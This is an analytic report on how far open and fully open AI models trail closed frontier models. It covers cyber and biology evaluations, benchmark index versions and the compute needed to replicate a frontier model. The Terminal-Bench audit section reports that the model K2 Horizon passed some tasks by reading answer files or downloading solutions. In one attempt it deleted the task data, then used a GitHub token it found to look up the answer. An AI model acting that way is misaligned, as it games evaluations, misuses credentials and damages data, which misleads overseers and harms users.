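A first success matters most when attackers lose little by failing. Criminals who go after many badly protected companies don't need any particular attack to work. Their average cost per success is the cost of a run divided by the success rate. At $50 a run, a model that succeeds one time in ten costs $500 per success, and one that succeeds six times in ten costs about $83. Even $500 is probably less than the price of 20 hours of an expert's time, so the three-and-a-half-month lag is the relevant one for this kind of crime.

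One success can also be enough when the result is reusable. An attacker can copy a working exploit and keep using it until the people at risk install a patch. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The flaws were already known, but the patches had not yet reached users. Three months earlier, Kimi K3 had failed to reach the most severe stage on any ExploitBench task. The two tests use different browsers, so we can't use them to measure a lag, but the Firefox result makes it risky to treat Kimi K3's failure as a lasting limit of open models.

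Reliability matters more against a well-defended target, such as a bank with a security team. A failed attempt there can warn the defenders, who may close the way in before the next attempt. The Last Ones is a poor guide to this threat because nobody is defending it and its designers deliberately left a route through. The worst-case lag is therefore probably longer for a bank than for a small company with old software, but the July tests don't show how much longer.

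AISI has since built a harder network, Zero Energy, which has no deliberate route through it and whose design went through a security review. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, tested three OpenAI models on this network with their hacking safeguards off. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Zero Energy still has no active defenders, but it is a much better model of a protected company. The test included no open-weight models, so the lag at this level of difficulty is unknown.

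### Biology has scores but no lag

In biology, the worry is that a model could help someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen. Closed models outscored human experts on some relevant tests early. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports a 2025 result from the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. A year later, SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, found that GPT-5.6 Sol beat every human expert on each of its knowledge tests (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*).

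The most direct comparison with open models dates from August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's pre-release tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well.

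This is a gap in points on one date, so it doesn't give a lag in months. But it suggests that open models were close to closed ones on this kind of question more than a year ago. If so, a restriction introduced now would come too late to delay that ability, though it might still delay stronger ones.

A newer result, on harmless biology, comes from Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), which tests whether models can work out facts about biological samples by analysing data. Kimi K3 scored 72.6%, slightly above the 71.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had first released a month before Kimi K3's weights came out. Kimi K3 got 74 attempts wrong and GPT-5.6 Sol got 78 wrong, so the two are effectively tied. Claude Opus 5 was well ahead at 79.3%. The test is a weak guide to dangerous abilities, and it counts refusals as failures, which can make a cautious closed model look less able than it is.

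Refusals can badly distort scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 declined more than 90% of the questions on one test about human pathogens, but scored higher than a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered. A comparison of raw scores would put such a model near the bottom. Refusals are also a poor indication of an open model's risk, because users can train them away.

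To measure the lag properly, evaluators would need to test closed and open models with refusals removed from both. SecureBio has done some of this for closed models. OpenAI gave SecureBio a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without learned refusals or outer filters, and that version set a record on a sensitive task that the normal version refused. CAISI, however, tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in safeguards in place. CAISI's biology questions also measure whether a model answers and in how much detail, not whether the answer is correct. For open models, OpenAI's August 2025 comparison comes closest, because OpenAI made it while testing how well gpt-oss-120b would resist tampering.

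Published data on the safeguards themselves are much better. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models and includes 398 questions that experts think a model should refuse to answer for the general public. The most cautious closed models refused nearly all of them, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. SecureBio also says that closed models are about four months ahead in capability. That figure matches Epoch's average for general ability, and SecureBio gives no measurement specific to biology, so it would be a mistake to cite the figure as evidence about biology.

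The data for a proper estimate may already exist. SecureBio publishes a Bio Capabilities Index that uses the same method as Epoch's index and covers more than three years of models from nine companies. An analyst could use it to calculate a lag in the same way as for general ability, but would need to correct for questions that models refused to answer.

Among specialised biology tools, Boltz-1, an open-source competitor to the protein-structure model AlphaFold 3, came out six months after it, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025–2026*. The lag was six months only if Boltz-1 matched AlphaFold 3 at release. Some developers of open biology models leave data on dangerous viruses out of training, but GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that this slows determined users more than it blocks them.

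The choice of threshold is also different in biology because mistakes take longer to find. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether a program works and can try again, but someone in a laboratory may spend weeks following a bad instruction, and a person without training may never work out what went wrong. Novices therefore need a reliable model, while experts can use a less reliable one by spotting its mistakes.

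Trials with people can show when novices start to benefit from a model, which scores on question sets can't. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a trial in which non-experts wrote plans for a virology experiment. Those using frontier AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan as those using only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Repeating the trial with successive open-weight models would show how long novices had to wait for similar help without a closed company's safeguards.

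## How far behind are models trained from scratch with public data and code?

When K2 Horizon 375B-A23B came out in September 2026, it was roughly as capable as the best closed models of nine months earlier. It is the largest fully open model and probably the strongest, so nine months is close to a best case. Nathan Lambert, who works on the fully open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, estimated in March 2025 that the lag was about 18 months.

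Fully open models are the closest thing to direct evidence about replicas trained from scratch, because anyone who can pay for the computing can try to repeat their training. A restriction that covered only weights would leave their data and code online.

### Six fully or nearly open releases

The compute figures below are rule-of-thumb estimates that leave out post-training.

| Model | Released | Weights (used per token) | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Published besides the weights | Closest dated match |
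|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 32B | November and December 2025 | 32B | About 6T | 1 × 10²⁴ | Data, code, checkpoints, logs | Qwen3 32B (open-weight, April 2025) |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 70B | 12T | 5 × 10²⁴ | Data for every stage, training history | Just below Qwen3-235B (open-weight, April 2025) |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 2026 | 70B | 17T | 7 × 10²⁴ | Data, code, recipes, checkpoints | None |
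| Instella-MoE | 2026 | 16B (2.8B) | 7.1T | 1 × 10²³ | Data mixtures, code, checkpoints | Slightly above Qwen3.5-4B (open-weight, 2026) |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2026 | 550B (55B) | — | — | Part of the data | None |
| K2 Horizon 375B-A23B | September 2026 | 375B (23.6B) | 15.1T | 2 × 10²⁴ | Pre-training data, code, checkpoints, logs | GPT-5.2 (closed, December 2025) |

Only K2 Horizon has a closed model in the last column. Developers of fully open models mostly compare them with open models of a similar size, so the lag behind closed models has to be worked out indirectly.

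In *Olmo 3*, the Interconnects newsletter post announcing the fully open models of that name, Lambert reports that the reasoning versions came within one or two points of Qwen3 models of the same size. Alibaba had released the Qwen3 models about seven months earlier, when they were already behind closed models. Lambert wants fully open models to be more than "replications of models that came out 6 to 12 months ago".

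K2-V2, the predecessor of K2 Horizon, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B and approached Qwen3-235B, which came out in April 2025, according to its developers' technical report, *K2-V2* (2025). On SemiAnalysis's tests, no open model matched OpenAI's o1 until May 2025. If these two results can be combined, K2-V2 had still not matched o1 in December 2025, 15 months after OpenAI released o1's preview version. The two comparisons used different tests, so this rough estimate is weaker evidence than a direct score, but it suggests that the lag had not fallen far below Lambert's 18 months.

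Instella-MoE is a much smaller model from the chipmaker AMD. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) report that the model's reasoning version averaged 73.2 across their tests, compared with 72.0 for Olmo 3 7B and 69.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. These results are useful evidence about small models, but they don't show how quickly anyone could match a frontier model.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra doesn't fully qualify because the company withheld part of the training data. The withheld data doesn't seem to have given it an advantage. K2 Horizon beats it on all 17 tests for which *K2-Horizon* gives both scores, while using less than half as many weights per token.

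Even "fully open" releases leave gaps in their documentation. In Islam and Zaman's audit, the 14 releases in the more open group met between 14 and 18 of the 24 criteria. Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 both met 17, but Olmo 3 lost the credit Olmo 2 had earned for reporting its final training compute and the other models it depended on. The K2 series fell from 17 to 15. K2 Horizon came out after the audit's cutoff, so it was not scored.

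None of the 41 releases documented the overlap between training data and test questions thoroughly enough for the audit. A model that has seen some of the questions will appear to have caught up sooner than it did. With fully open models, outsiders can at least search the training data for the test questions.

### Three scores for K2 Horizon

K2 Horizon's published scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index are 47, 37.8 and 31. The scores differ because Artificial Analysis changed the tests several times in the autumn of 2026, not because the model got worse. Only the 47 can be compared with the scores of earlier closed models.

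The score of 47 is from version 4.1.1 of the index. *K2-Horizon* reports that its developers ran the tests under that version, and Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 on 4 September, the day after the model's launch. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test on which K2 Horizon scores 87%, added two harder tests of office work and long documents, and gave more weight to private questions.

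The 37.8 comes from LLMBase's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B* page, which doesn't name the version. It is probably 4.2. The page also lists a coding score of 61.5, which fits a weighted average of K2 Horizon's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (70.2%) and SciCode (42.7%), and Artificial Analysis replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with a newer edition in version 4.3.

The score of 31 comes from Artificial Analysis' page for the model, *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*. The page includes a test of workflows in business software, which suggests the score uses version 4.3 or later of the index, because AutomationBench-AA was added in version 4.3. It could be version 5, which kept that test, but then K2 Horizon would be only one point below GLM-5.3, which seems too close given how far apart the two models are on other tests.

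Mixing versions would distort the gap. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 59. That looks like a 28-point gap when compared with K2 Horizon's 31, but only 12 points when compared with the 47.

### From 47 points to nine months

The closed models nearest to 47 points came out when Artificial Analysis was using older tests, so their scores need converting. In January 2026, on version 4.0 of its index, GPT-5.2 had 51 points, Claude Opus 4.5 had 49 and Gemini 3 Pro had 48. The next version lowered scores. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, had 61 points on version 4.0, according to lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), and 56 in July.

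Scores then rose slightly. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51 in July and 52 in August. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June and 53 in August, when Willison (2026) put it one point above Luna. Subtracting five points from GPT-5.2's score and adding back one or two gives it about 47 or 48 on version 4.1.1, level with K2 Horizon. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, almost nine months before K2 Horizon came out.

This conversion could easily be wrong by two or three points. If GPT-5.2 would have scored higher, the earliest match might be Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro, which came out only a few weeks before it. If it would have scored lower, the earliest match would be a newer model and the lag would be shorter. The lag was still probably more than six months, because K2 Horizon scored six points below GLM-5.2, which had only just matched GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 was six months old in September. A reasonable range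 is six to ten months.

The release-day lag has therefore roughly halved since Lambert's estimate, and nearly all of the improvement came from one model. The typical lag, which also counts the months between releases, has changed much less. If K2-V2 was 15 months behind in December 2025 and nothing fully open surpassed it until K2 Horizon, the lag grew to 24 months before falling to nine. By early December 2026, it would have grown back to almost twelve. On those assumptions, the lag averaged about 17 months over the year.

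That average is rough, because K2-V2's lag comes from two different sets of tests, and another fully open model may have shortened the wait. But it shows why nine months is too optimistic as a general figure. Only a handful of groups train large models and publish everything, so strong releases are far apart.

### K2 Horizon's results in detail

The nine-month figure also hides large differences between abilities. *K2-Horizon* compares the model with four open-weight models and three closed ones. The table shows some of the results as percentages, except for GDPval-AA, which is an Elo rating.

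| Test | K2 Horizon | Nemotron 3 Ultra | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon-Verified (using software tools) | 65.3 | 34.3 | 59.9 | 67.5 | 64.8 | 71.6 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 34.0 | 14.2 | 34.6 | 31.1 | 28.7 | 37.3 |
| GDPval-AA (office work) | 1,441 | 1,162 | 1,498 | 1,569 | 1,503 | 1,584 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 70.2 | 53.9 | 77.9 | 80.9 | 75.7 | 80.5 |
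| SciCode (scientific programming) | 42.7 | 39.9 | 50.5 | 52.5 | 50.1 | 53.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 32.0 | 28.4 | 41.1 | 39.5 | 38.5 | 41.3 |
| CritPt (research physics) | 8.6 | 3.1 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 22.9 | 16.9 |

On Toolathlon-Verified, K2 Horizon scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Terra, which was less than two months old. But on CritPt, it scored about half as high as the weakest of the three closed models. A single estimate of the lag in general ability could therefore mislead someone worried about a particular use. An agent that operates software well may arrive much sooner than one that can do research-level physics.

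The choice of closed models makes K2 Horizon look more competitive than it is. Luna and Terra are the weaker versions of GPT-5.6, and the developers left out Sol, the strongest. They also ran Terra at its "high" reasoning setting rather than the maximum, which they used for Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Even so, K2 Horizon outscored all the tested closed models on only one of the 17 measures that included a closed model's score.

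That measure, from a test called AA-Omniscience, is how often a model avoids making up an answer when it doesn't know the right one. K2 Horizon scored 74.7% and Luna scored 7.4%. During reinforcement learning, K2 Horizon's developers gave it partial credit for admitting ignorance on questions that had an answer, and none for answering wrongly. Admitting ignorance is good in an assistant, but it is weak evidence of how much the model can do. On the accuracy part of the same test, K2 Horizon got 23.0% right and Luna got 42.7%.

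*K2-Horizon* also omits Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B from the table for its largest model, including it only in the table for its 32-billion-weight model. Across the two tables, Qwen 3.8 27B beats the 375-billion-weight flagship on six of nine shared measures, including Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 79.8% to 70.2%. Willison reports an index score of 52 for Qwen 3.8 27B, compared with K2 Horizon's 47. The best fully open model was therefore behind a much smaller open-weight model released a few weeks earlier.

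### The audit of the coding score

To their credit, the developers checked their own result on Terminal-Bench 2.1. K2 Horizon tried each of the benchmark's 89 tasks eight times and passed 500 of the 712 attempts, which gives the published 70.2%. The developers then had GPT-5.6 Sol read the record of every passing attempt and judge whether the model had really solved the task.

Sol flagged 24 of the 500 successes, across ten tasks. In eight of them, the model read the expected answer from files left over from the task's setup. In four, it downloaded the benchmark's solution. During one of those attempts, it accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover, found a GitHub access token on the machine, and used the token to look up the task online. Counting all 24 as failures lowers the score to 66.9%.

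A drop of 3.3 points wouldn't change the lag much. Comparing the corrected score with the closed models' uncorrected ones would also be unfair, since some of their successes may have the same problem. The judge is a language model and may have missed cases or flagged legitimate ones.

Practice with the benchmark's software is probably a bigger problem. After reinforcement learning and merging, K2 Horizon passed 46.1% of attempts. The developers then trained it on demonstrations, many of them recorded in the same terminal software that the benchmark uses, and the pass rate rose to 70.2%. Some of that gain came from useful skills, such as waiting for a slow command instead of repeatedly cancelling it, and some came from learning the software's reply format. Rejected replies fell from 3.26 per attempt to 0.11.

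Companies with closed models may do similar training, so this doesn't prove that K2 Horizon's score is inflated relative to theirs. A better check is a test that nobody has trained for. The K2 Horizon team built MathErrataBench for this purpose, in which models look for 717 known errors in 200 mathematics preprints. K2 Horizon, which had no training for the task, found 35.7% of the errors. The open-weight GLM-5.3 found 51.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 54.1% and GPT-6 Astra 77.4%.

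The scoring doesn't penalise false alarms, which helped GPT-6 Astra because it reported about 15 errors per paper, while the others reported two to seven. But that can't explain why K2 Horizon scored so far below GLM-5.3. The test didn't include any closed models from 2025, so its results can't show how many months the lag is.

### Have the promised data and code appeared?

Most of the material promised for K2 Horizon is now public, but it was late. On launch day, 3 September, MBZUAI (2026), the university behind the models, announced that every model came with its weights, code, training data and methodology. But the university's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), which built the models, wrote on the download page for a compressed version of the flagship, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, that it had released the final weights and that the data, training code and intermediate checkpoints would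 follow.

By November, *K2-Horizon* linked to all of these. The pre-training data comes in five collections. The largest, at 8.37 terabytes, consists of examples of reasoning, planning, games and rewritten text. Anyone hoping to repeat the training had to wait up to two months longer than someone who only wanted to use the model, so the delay for a replica that starts from the published recipe should be counted from the autumn rather than from launch day.

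The material for the later stages is less complete, because the university released only the programs that generate the data and bought some of the reasoning tasks from outside vendors. K2-V2 was more open in this respect. Its model card, LLM360's *K2-V2*, lists a public data mixture for each of the model's three stages. Regenerated data would probably be good enough for a replica, but the programs need suitable models to run. K2 Horizon's developers used open-weight models from other companies.

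*Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic-language models built from K2 Horizon, describes every part of K2 Horizon as public. But the developers started with its finished weights, so their work doesn't test whether the published data and code are enough to rebuild the model.

The release also includes practical knowledge that companies usually keep private. While pre-training the flagship, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times, mostly because the model's prediction error had suddenly jumped. Once, the run restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times and got past the problem only after the team went back further. The logs and checkpoints show which settings led to these problems and how the team recovered, which could save anyone repeating the work some expensive mistakes.

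### Money, knowledge and choice of data

Fully open models lag partly because of small budgets. Their developers are mostly universities and nonprofit institutes. Lambert describes Olmo 3, which has more than 60 authors, as the biggest project Ai2 had ever taken on. K2 Horizon's developers had enough resources for a much larger model, but they still skipped reinforcement learning for two of the six models in the family.

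If money is the main obstacle, fully open models should do best at small sizes, where training is cheap, and some evidence suggests they do. K2 Horizon's 7-billion-weight model solves 72.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while the open-weight Qwen3.5 9B solves 50.8%. Instella-MoE also beats similarly sized open-weight models on its developers' tests. A much larger fully open run, such as Marin's 535-billion-weight model, should show whether the same recipes work as well with more computing power.

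Money explains only part of the difference between models. K2-V2 took more than twice as much pre-training compute as K2 Horizon but only approached the performance of an open-weight model from April 2025. The same institute built both, so most of K2 Horizon's improvement over K2-V2 must have come from better data, methods and model design, including synthetic text made with other models. Qwen 3.8 27B uses about as many weights per token as K2 Horizon, so unless Alibaba trained it on far more text, its advantage probably comes from better data or post-training, or from learning from a larger model.

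Some developers also accept a longer lag for legal or ethical reasons. Xu and colleagues trained Apertus only on openly available data, excluded material with restrictive licences, and removed text from websites that had opted out, even if it was collected before they did so. They also included text in more than a thousand languages. A group trying to replicate a dangerous ability as fast as possible would have no reason to do any of this, so Apertus is a poor guide to how long such a group would take.

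Open-weight developers such as Moonshot don't have the closed companies' weights either, and they get within four to eight months of the frontier with large budgets and their own data. A well-funded group that relied on public data and code would probably trail the frontier by something between that and the year or more typical of fully open models. It would have more money than a university but lack Moonshot's private data and experience.

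This range depends on recipes that were behind the frontier when their developers published them. No closed frontier company has published its training data and code, so nobody has observed how long an outsider would need to repeat a frontier run with the original recipe. A group with that recipe wouldn't have to discover which data and methods work, so its main constraint would be computing power.

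## How long should a replica take, given the computing power it needs?

An experienced team that already has the chips can train a model of K2 Horizon's size from public data and code in about four to six months. Matching a closed frontier model is much harder, because its developer may have used a couple of hundred times as much computing power. A simple formula suggests that a team on a small, fixed budget would have to wait roughly two to five years for better methods to make up the difference. Fully open models have caught up much faster, so some of the formula's assumptions must be wrong.

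### Marin 535B-A23B, from chips to finished run

The training run for Marin 535B-A23B is unusually well documented for its size, because its developers published the plans and logs while it was still going. The model has 535 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them for each token. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that pre-training finished on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took 6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than K2 Horizon took. The true total is a little higher because the rule leaves out some of the arithmetic in the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones.

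The team had 768 NVIDIA GB200 chips, about eleven racks of 72, from 15 July. Dial's schedule allowed about 25 days for preparation and 80 for training, with 15 in reserve. Training began in mid-August. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), an announcement from Open Athena, the nonprofit behind the project, gave 1 December as the expected end of pre-training. The run finished almost four weeks earlier, 113 days after the chips became available.

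It is too early to say how far the model trails closed ones. Open Athena publicly predicted its score on Paloma, a test of how well a model predicts text, and Dial's post includes the training loss (the model's average prediction error) for the whole run. Neither measure can be converted into a lag in months. To estimate that lag, the team would have to post-train the model and test it on the kind of work people do with closed models.

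### Which parts public data and code shorten

Publishing training data and code does not shorten the wait for hardware. The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, the charity of NVIDIA's chief executive and his wife, donated Marin's computing power. Open Athena says that computing on this scale is out of reach for most academic labs and nonprofits, and even for most companies that train models. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, says the supplier delivered the chips several weeks early, which he treats as rare luck. A group that has to raise the money and wait for chips could easily spend longer doing so than training the model.

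Public releases help most directly with preparing data. One member of Marin's ten-person team found most of the 20 trillion tokens of source data and ran the experiments that set the final mixture. The project publishes its data recipe, so the next team can skip the search and most of those experiments, though it still has to download and process the text.

Public records can also save a lot of trial and error. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that, in some cases, 82% of a training effort goes into exploratory work rather than the final model. At that ratio, the experiments behind an 80-day final run would take another year on the same chips. No replica would save the full 82%. The estimate doesn't describe a typical effort, and it measures work, not calendar time, so a team that runs many experiments in parallel saves fewer months than the percentage suggests.

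The history of an earlier model, Marin 32B, better shows the work that a later team can avoid. During the first 70,000 training steps, the loss jumped far more often than it had in the project's 8-billion-weight model. The developers limited the size of each update and skipped suspicious ones, but from step 80,000 they could no longer prevent serious jumps. They then rebuilt the training algorithm's internal state and tried a different algorithm, but neither worked for long. Finally, they added QK-Norm, which rescales some of the values inside the attention layers, and the jumps disappeared.

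Near the end of the same run, the developers discovered that questions from a mathematics test were in the training data and that their shuffling method was grouping similar documents together. They discarded 1.07 trillion tokens of training, equal to a sixth of the finished model's training, and repeated that stage. The Marin retrospective describes each failure and its fix, so another team can start with the fixes. The 535-billion-weight model uses a version of the same rescaling, and two smaller models the project trained in between had no jumps.

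Some problems appear only on a team's own machines. Marin moved from Google's chips to NVIDIA's for the new run, and tests before the launch exposed a numerical fault that affected about one test run in ten. Dial wanted the team to use the new hardware as heavily as possible in the month before launch, to find faults nobody had thought to look for. A team repeating the run on different chips would need a similar month of testing.

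Good public tools reduce the number of people a replica needs. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes one researcher keeping that run going all summer. Money for chips is therefore a bigger obstacle than staff, at least for repeating a run whose recipe already exists.

The length of the main run depends mostly on the number of chips. Arcee's *Trinity Large* reports that pre-training an open-weight model on 17 trillion tokens took 33 days. That model uses 13 billion weights per token, so it needed about half as much compute as Marin's. Published methods can also shorten this stage. Hall reports that a 129-billion-weight Marin model trained 3.6 times as fast as it would have with the project's earlier recipe. The theoretical speed-up was 6.7 times, but the hardware ran the new design less efficiently.

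Post-training is the weak point of a public recipe. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) says that good public data for reinforcement learning is very scarce and that the open software for it is less mature than what the leading companies use. Feuer's team made more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball, a Marin model with 67 billion weights. The released version descends from 14 of them, through four training techniques. Feuer still puts Snowball 9 to 15 months behind the best open-weight models of similar size, which are behind closed ones.

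The time for this last stage varies a lot. K2 Horizon's post-training took 13.3 days, excluding the months its developers spent learning what to do. Hall wrote on 3 September that the Marin team was finishing Snowball, and the release came eight weeks later. Adding two to eight weeks to Marin's 25 days of preparation and 80 days of training gives roughly four to six months from the arrival of the chips.

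### The catch-up formula

That estimate is for a model on the scale of K2 Horizon. The leading companies don't publish their training compute, but if a frontier run takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Marin's 768 chips would need about 44 years at the same speed. A team in that position has to find a much bigger budget or wait until better methods reduce the compute needed to reach the same ability.

The wait depends on three quantities:

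t = ln(R) / (ln a + ln k)

Here R is the compute of the frontier run divided by the compute the team can afford today. Each year, better methods divide the compute needed for a given ability by *a*, and the compute the team can afford grows by a factor of *k*. After *t* years, the ratio of compute needed to compute the team can afford has fallen by a factor of (a × k)ᵗ. The team catches up when that factor equals R, and taking logarithms gives the formula.

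For a team with Marin's budget, R is 5 × 10²⁶ divided by 2.5 × 10²⁴, or about 200. If methods improve threefold a year and the budget stays fixed (k = 1), the team waits 4.8 years. If the budget also grows fourfold a year, it waits 2.1 years. These are the waits to match today's frontier model, not the frontier at that later date. Preparation and training add months unless the team starts early.

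The result is very sensitive to *a*, as these waiting times in years show.

| Yearly improvement in methods (a) | Fixed budget (k = 1) | Budget grows 2.5× a year | Budget grows 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 7.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 3× | 4.8 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 10× | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 20× | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 50× | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

An error in R matters less, because the formula uses the logarithm of R. If the frontier run took 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the assumed figure, the wait at *a* = 10 on a fixed budget would fall from 2.3 years to 1.6.

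### How fast do methods and budgets improve?

For some time, the standard estimate of algorithmic progress was threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three figures that roughly agree with it: an Epoch AI estimate that the compute required halves every eight months, a study of open models that found about threefold a year, and a guess of about fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Epoch estimate covers only pre-training, so it excludes the large gains that have since come from teaching models to reason.

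A newer estimate from Epoch AI is higher. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, including post-training. Ho gives an 80% interval of 2 to 50 and admits that the guess might change from one day to the next. The uncertainty is wide because few developers report their training compute and no benchmark stays informative long enough to show the trend.

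The formula should use the rate at which followers catch up, which can differ from the rate at which the leaders improve. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measured the catch-up rate directly. For each level of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to estimate how fast that minimum fell. The median rate across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold.

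Those results are shaky because the rates for individual levels range from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, and some of the lines rest on two models. A critic in the comments pointed out that newer models are also more likely to have been trained for the tests, which would exaggerate the improvement. Scher's overall estimate, which takes other studies into account, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The critic's forecast for one level of the index implied a drop of about 13-fold over the following year, which is close to Scher's estimate.

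Magic reports an even larger improvement in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). The company says its recipe matches the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, before post-training, with about a fiftieth of the compute, at a cost of around $0.5 million. Magic measured this by how well the models predict text they haven't seen, and the saving ranged from 45-fold to 127-fold depending on the kind of text. The comparison is with a single open-weight model, so it doesn't give a yearly rate of improvement, and a model that predicts text well won't necessarily be a good agent. But the result suggests that DeepSeek's recipe used far more compute than necessary.

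Tenfold a year is a reasonable middle value, though it is much less certain than a single number makes it look. Ho thinks that most of the improvement comes from better data rather than cleverer algorithms, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. This matters because a new algorithm spreads as soon as someone publishes it, but a replica only benefits from better data if that data, or a good substitute, is public.

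The latest figures on budget growth are for the leading AI developers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Anthropic's compute spending as growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the growth in new AI computing capacity worldwide at about 2.5-fold a year. A team that kept a constant share of that new capacity would have *k* = 2.5.

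Fully open developers haven't achieved even fourfold growth. Marin 32B took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025, so the 2026 run only doubled the project's largest compute budget. The K2 series' pre-training compute fell by more than half from K2-V2 to K2 Horizon. Fourfold growth is plausible for a government programme or a company with rich investors, but for a university or nonprofit the fixed-budget column is closer to recent experience.

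### Why spreading old abilities doesn't stop the frontier

A team that takes two years to match today's frontier models will still be behind the frontier when it does. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why with a simple framework in which a model's performance depends on how much its developer spends on training compute. As hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, any given level of spending buys better performance.

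"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" describes two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more groups can afford to reach any given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model. The largest investors benefit from this too, so they usually discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and smaller groups get them later.

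The catch-up formula describes only the access effect. Suppose that methods improve tenfold a year, a small team's budget stays fixed, and a leading company's budget grows fourfold a year. After 2.3 years, the small team can reproduce the frontier model it set out to match, but the company now has about 4,900 times the team's compute, up from 200 times at the start. The ability has still spread, which is what matters for a weight restriction. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network only needs a model that is good enough to do it, even if better models exist.

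Pilz and colleagues identify one situation in which the leaders do lose their advantage, which is when a task has a performance ceiling beyond which a better model is no more useful. Models reached that ceiling for recognising handwritten digits in the early 2000s. Once the leaders are near a ceiling, better methods help only the groups behind them. If a harmful task has a low ceiling, defenders can't count on having a more capable model than the attackers.

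### Why real models catch up sooner

K2 Horizon is a good test of the formula because its training compute is public. It took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train and roughly matched GPT-5.2 with a nine-month lag. If GPT-5.2 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, training methods would have had to become more than a thousand times as efficient each year to explain this, and hardly anyone believes they improve that fast.

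Part of the answer may be that GPT-5.2 took less compute than that. Ho notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly, but used only about a fifth of the training compute. Companies competing to be first may use far more compute than an ability requires. If GPT-5.2 took 10²⁶ FLOP, the necessary improvement falls to about 170-fold a year, which is still far above Ho's range but just inside Scher's.

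Post-training also makes the formula a poor fit. The formula treats progress as a steady yearly rate, but the arrival of reasoning models was more like a jump. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with about ten times more compute. A follower who learns how to train reasoning models gets most of that gain at once. The formula also counts pre-training compute but leaves out much of the work that now makes models useful.

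K2 Horizon may also be further behind GPT-5.2 than its index score suggests, partly because it was trained for one coding test. If the true lag were 18 months instead of nine, methods would still have had to improve about 13-fold a year with the lower compute figure and 38-fold with the higher one, though those rates are within the published ranges.

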